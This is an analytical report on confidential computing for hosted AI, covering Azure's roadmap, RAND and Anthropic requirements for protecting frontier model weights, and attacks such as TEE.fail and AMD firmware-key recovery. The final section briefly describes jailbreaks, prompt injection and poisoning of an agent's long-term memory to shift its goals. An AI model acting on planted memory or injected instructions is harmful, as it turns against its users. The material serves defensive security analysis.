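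Confidential tenancy deals with attacks that attestation and ledgers can miss. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over a program after the TEE has started, the program's fingerprint stays the same and its ledger entry is still correct. The danger grows when several TEEs pass data to one another. In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) note that independently developed TEEs must then trust one another not to leak the data they exchange, an assumption they call fragile and unrealistic for modern cloud services. Hosted AI already passes data between services. Russinovich explained in a 2024 post that most language models on Azure rely on a separate service to filter harmful content from prompts and answers, so that service has to read them too.

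The proposed remedy is the Virtual Data Diode, which the Confidential Computing Consortium describes in *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) as a one-way gate that gives the customer cryptographic control over which data can leave. It extends an idea from the 2024 design, whose gateway limited the inference program's outbound connections. In the slides, an agent runs alongside the service inside its VM, and attestation covers the network policy as well as the code. A customer could therefore check where a service can send data before trusting it with any.

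In a talk on the same day as the keynote, Delignat-Lavaud (2026) proposed extending this protection to everything in a customer's cloud account, including its virtual machines, hosted AI models, and identity and key management services. The customer would control all movement of data into, out of and within the account. Microsoft's operators would still sometimes need to read logs or make repairs, but the customer could review and approve each action.

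According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the aim is to prevent even a compromised or legally compelled provider from extracting the data. The slides show an attested hypervisor beneath the service, so the restrictions on traffic appear to depend partly on the hypervisor, which ordinary confidential VMs leave outside the TCB. The customer's policy also has to be strict, because if it allowed a service to send logs to an outside monitoring system, an attacker who took over the service could put recordings in the logs. Neither the slides nor the abstract of Delignat-Lavaud's talk reports any tests of the diode, and Converge Digest describes confidential tenancy as part of a roadmap.

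The June 2026 slides also still list the confidential inferencing service for Whisper as a preview, 21 months after Microsoft announced it. Russinovich said in 2024 that Microsoft would extend the technology to a broader range of models, but Whisper is the only hosted AI model among the confidential services on the slides. An organization that wanted similar protection for a chatbot on Azure could rent confidential GPU VMs but would have to build the rest of the service itself.

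## How well the protection holds and what it adds to frontier AI security, 2024 to 2026

Some developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now treat the theft of model weights as a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss, because a thief could use the model for cyberattacks or other harm. Russinovich argues for confidential computing mostly on other grounds.

### How Russinovich links confidential computing to AI

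At an AI hardware conference in September 2022, Russinovich argued that organizations could use TEEs to combine data they would not otherwise share. HPCwire reported his example of the Royal Bank of Canada, which combined its data with that of merchants and consumers to target offers, without any party having access to the data. "This is the future of advertising," he said. Intel's *Azure CTO Talks Confidential Computing and Confidential AI* summarizes a video interview in which he and Intel's Anil Rao presented the technology as a way to protect intellectual property and data. The summary covers AI safety measures separately, under guidelines for responsible development.

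In 2025 Russinovich turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Microsoft describes an interview in which he discussed information leaks and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. His keynote slides from June 2026 cover untrusted infrastructure, compromised services and sovereignty, meaning an organization's control over its own data and computing, but do not mention the theft of frontier models. In September 2026 he appeared on an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) podcast; he chairs the foundation's board. OpenSSF's *Balancing AI and Software Security with Mark Russinovich* (2026) lists hardware attestation and model safety as separate topics of the conversation.

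In these talks and interviews, Russinovich argues for confidential computing on the grounds of privacy, intellectual property and the risk from insiders. The argument that it could keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands comes from AI developers and the research organization RAND.

### The frontier case

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for GPUs and other AI chips. OpenAI wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt model weights for particular GPUs and keep the weights encrypted until they were loaded. It also wanted to keep unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians from accessing the weights.

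OpenAI called the technology "still nascent" and wrote that "its success is far from given". Processors with confidential computing had already shown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI expected GPUs to have them too. It meant its other measures, including network isolation and physical security, to hold if one control failed. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes GPU confidential computing as part of a core security team's work. This shows that OpenAI is investing in the technology, but not that it already runs its frontier models this way.

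RAND set out stricter conditions in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, summarizes them. RAND defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that their developers must withstand theft attempts by state-sponsored groups and, at SL5, by the most capable nation-states. For these models RAND strongly recommends confidential computing "when available", under three conditions:

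- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- Auditors have checked the code in the TEE to ensure that it does not leak the weights, and the code is fixed in advance and signed.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could build such a system. They separate two goals, keeping data (prompts and answers) confidential and keeping the model (weights and architecture) confidential. A service can do either or both. The developer encrypts the finished model and stores it. A general-purpose loading program in a TEE then obtains the key through attestation, as in the 2021 paper's diagnosis service. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud provider and users can all inspect it.

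The paper sets out design principles and does not describe a working service. It covers only inference, so a careless backup of the weights elsewhere could still defeat the scheme. It also leaves out the security of the links between AI chips, which matters because frontier models run on many chips at once.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, spoke the day after Russinovich's June 2026 keynote. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding software flaws, and Clinton expects that within two to five years developers will use such models to remove security bugs before releasing software. The abstract of his talk says that this advantage for defenders "inverts overnight" if the weights leak, and calls confidential computing "the control that protects the control." His slides for *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (Clinton, 2026)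 are more measured and describe confidential computing as "part of the solution".

Hardware support for confidential computing is uneven. Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In April 2026, elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Clinton's slides from two months later cite advances on all three platforms but don't specify how complete the protection is on each. If a developer keeps copies of the same weights on several kinds of chip, a thief can target the least protected copy.

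### Seven threats to one set of weights

Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights in a cloud and runs them on confidential GPUs. The protection varies a great deal with the attacker:

| Threat | Effect of confidential computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Stopped | The thief can keep the encrypted copy and wait for a way to decrypt it |
| Malicious host administrator | Stopped if the hardware and firmware are sound | Flaws that let the administrator forge attestations |
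| Compromised hypervisor | Stopped if the hardware and firmware are sound | Side channels and malicious interrupts |
| Technician with physical access | Made harder | Cheap devices that tap or redirect memory traffic |
| Compromised service code | Largely untouched | The code runs inside the TEE, where the weights are readable |
| Authorized insider | Made harder | Power to change the key release policy or the approved code |
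| User who jailbreaks the model or copies its behavior | Untouched | The attack uses the service's ordinary answers |

Ordinary disk encryption already protects data on a stolen disk, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. Confidential computing adds the most protection against the administrator and the hypervisor.

### Attacks from the host

A hypervisor that cannot read a confidential VM's memory still schedules the VM's work and delivers its interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and handle an event), and researchers have repeatedly exploited this control. *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) cites WeSee, a 2024 attack that used malicious interrupts to break AMD's protection. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites TDXdown, which ran Intel's confidential VMs one step at a time and counted their instructions. Russinovich and his co-authors had already named side channels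 as a risk in 2021.

Chip makers usually respond to such flaws with firmware updates. The attestation includes the firmware version, so a customer can withhold her key from any machine without the fix. This works only if an attacker cannot forge the version number.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) presents an attack on one generation of AMD processors. The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely. The attack does not require physical access to the server.

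AMD tries to prevent forgery by giving each firmware version a different signing key. Every processor holds a secret root seed, which it hashes repeatedly at startup. Older firmware receives the result of more rounds of hashing. In simplified form, version 10 receives the seed after 245 rounds and version 11 receives it after 244. Version 11 can compute version 10's value by hashing once more, but going the other way would require reversing a hash, which is not feasible. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore cannot sign as a newer version.

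The scheme fails if an attacker obtains the root seed, because every version's key is derived from it. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on AMD's secure processor, the built-in processor that signs attestations, by exploiting a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021. They were then able to recover the seed because AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that protect it but had not properly blocked software from writing to them. With the seed, an attacker could produce a valid attestation for any firmware version, and a model owner's key release policy could not distinguish the forgery from a genuine report.

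This attack breaks a central security guarantee of SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on third-generation EPYC (Milan) chips, in their own test machine. HPCwire reported in 2022 that Azure's confidential AI infrastructure used Milan chips, although Azure has since added newer ones. AMD acknowledged the first stage of the attack, asked the researchers to delay publication until 12 May 2026 and issued a security brief. A model owner could avoid this attack by releasing keys only to newer processor generations.

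### Physical access

In October 2022 Russinovich told Microsoft's Ignite conference that nothing outside an enclave could see or tamper with the data inside. *Cloud Providers Throw Their Weight Behind Confidential Computing* (Shah, 2022) quotes him as adding, "That includes people with physical access to the server". The claim was stronger than the hardware could support. His own 2021 paper had noted the high cost of protecting memory integrity against physical attack.

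Two teams published attacks in 2025 that contradict the statement. Both used an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University developed Battering RAM, an attack on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard. The device it uses cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and the attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard. While the machine is running, the device creates memory aliases, in which two addresses lead to the same place. The same group had disclosed a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, which Intel and AMD had fixed in software. SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM got past those defenses and broke both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP.

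TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended such attacks to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and let the researchers inspect all the memory traffic in a server. The traffic is encrypted, but if a processor writes the same value to the same location twice, the same encrypted block appears both times. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), explains that an observer can build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their likely contents.

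The researchers used this weakness to extract secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took about 15 minutes. The team also forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification system gave it the highest trust rating.

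The attack also compromised NVIDIA's GPU protection. With a stolen processor key, the researchers could run AI workloads without any TEE protection while the customer's checks on the processor and the GPU still passed. A model owner might therefore release her key to a machine whose operator can read the weights.

The attacker also may not need to enter the data center that normally runs the model. If the owner's policy accepts any genuine processor, the attacker could extract a key from a server they bought themselves. The VC3 prototype guarded against this in 2015 by requiring a second signature from the cloud provider. *Proof of Cloud* proposes providing evidence that a confidential VM is running in a known data center.

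Newer GPUs encrypt more of the data's path, but they do not solve this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link to the processor. The processor's half of the evidence is still a TDX attestation, the kind that the TEE.fail attack forged.

Intel replied that it still considered attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD also called TEE.fail out of scope and planned no firmware updates. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel could not fix the problem with a processor update, because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. Microsoft does not appear to have published a separate reply. The Hacker News knew of no use of TEE.fail in a real attack.

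Locked buildings, guards and cameras still make it hard to install an interposer in an Azure data center. But a customer who relies on them is again trusting Microsoft's staff and suppliers, and Russinovich wanted to make that trust unnecessary. This matters most for frontier models, because a state might recruit a technician or tamper with servers before delivery. Intel and AMD say their current server processors do not defend against interposers, so these processors do not meet RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5.

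RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a practical guide to securing AI, lists Azure and the Intel and AMD technologies among its off-the-shelf solutions. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 attacks show that the claim is false for the server chips on the list.

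### Code and people with permission

The TEE protects whatever program it runs, including a flawed one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could take control of the program through a bug in how it reads prompts, or through a flaw in the operating system or in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. An attacker could also break into the build environment, where the developer turns source code into the finished program, and add a hidden function that leaks the weights.

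The paper recommends including as little outside software as possible and having several parties build the program independently and compare the results. Microsoft's ledger can help auditors find bad code that has already been released. The planned Virtual Data Diode would limit where hijacked code could send data.

Developers also have to remove old versions of the loading program from the key release policy. If a company fixes a serious flaw but leaves the old version in the policy, an attacker who controls the host can start that version, which still receives the key, and exploit the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

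An authorized insider may not need a flaw at all, as the example of the hospital's recordings showed. If the developer keeps its key in the cloud provider's key management service, an administrator of the developer's cloud account, or someone who steals her password, can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key:

| Location of the key | Advantage | Remaining risk |
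|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | Easiest to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | A hacked account or cloud provider could change the policy |
| Developer's own server | The cloud provider cannot change the policy | The developer must secure the server and its connection to the TEE, and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the inference TEE | The key never leaves the protected boundary | Hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

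They read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key to stay inside the TEE. Azure's standard arrangement keeps the key in a separate hardware security module, which is closer to the cloud provider's key service. This is convenient and much safer than leaving the key in a file, but it appears to fall short of the requirement.

For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when the inference service has to decrypt the weights, and logging every decryption so that developers can trace misuse.

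None of this stops an employee who can copy the weights before anyone encrypts them. Developers normally train a model outside a TEE and encrypt it only when it is finished. They could train it inside a TEE or destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat both as optional additions to their main design.

### Users and the model's own behavior

Confidential computing does not stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Attestation still succeeds because the approved program is running on genuine hardware, and the TEE encrypts the harmful answer and sends it to the user. Confidential inferencing can also make such misuse harder to detect, because the company can no longer read the prompts. The company would have to run its misuse filters inside the TEE and decide in advance what they may report.

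Agents have a similar weakness. At the June 2026 summit, Intel's Raghu Yeluri argued that proving the right code ran is no longer enough. He warned, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium, that attackers could plant material in an agent's long-term memory that gradually changes its goals. Attestation covers the agent's code and configuration, so it would not reveal the change.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's behavior without stealing its weights, by training another model on many of its answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a confidential model needs defenses against attempts to reconstruct it from the deployed service, but memory encryption and attestation do not provide them. The 2021 paper suggests limiting queries and adding noise, which would slow copying, but a determined competitor could spread its queries over many accounts.
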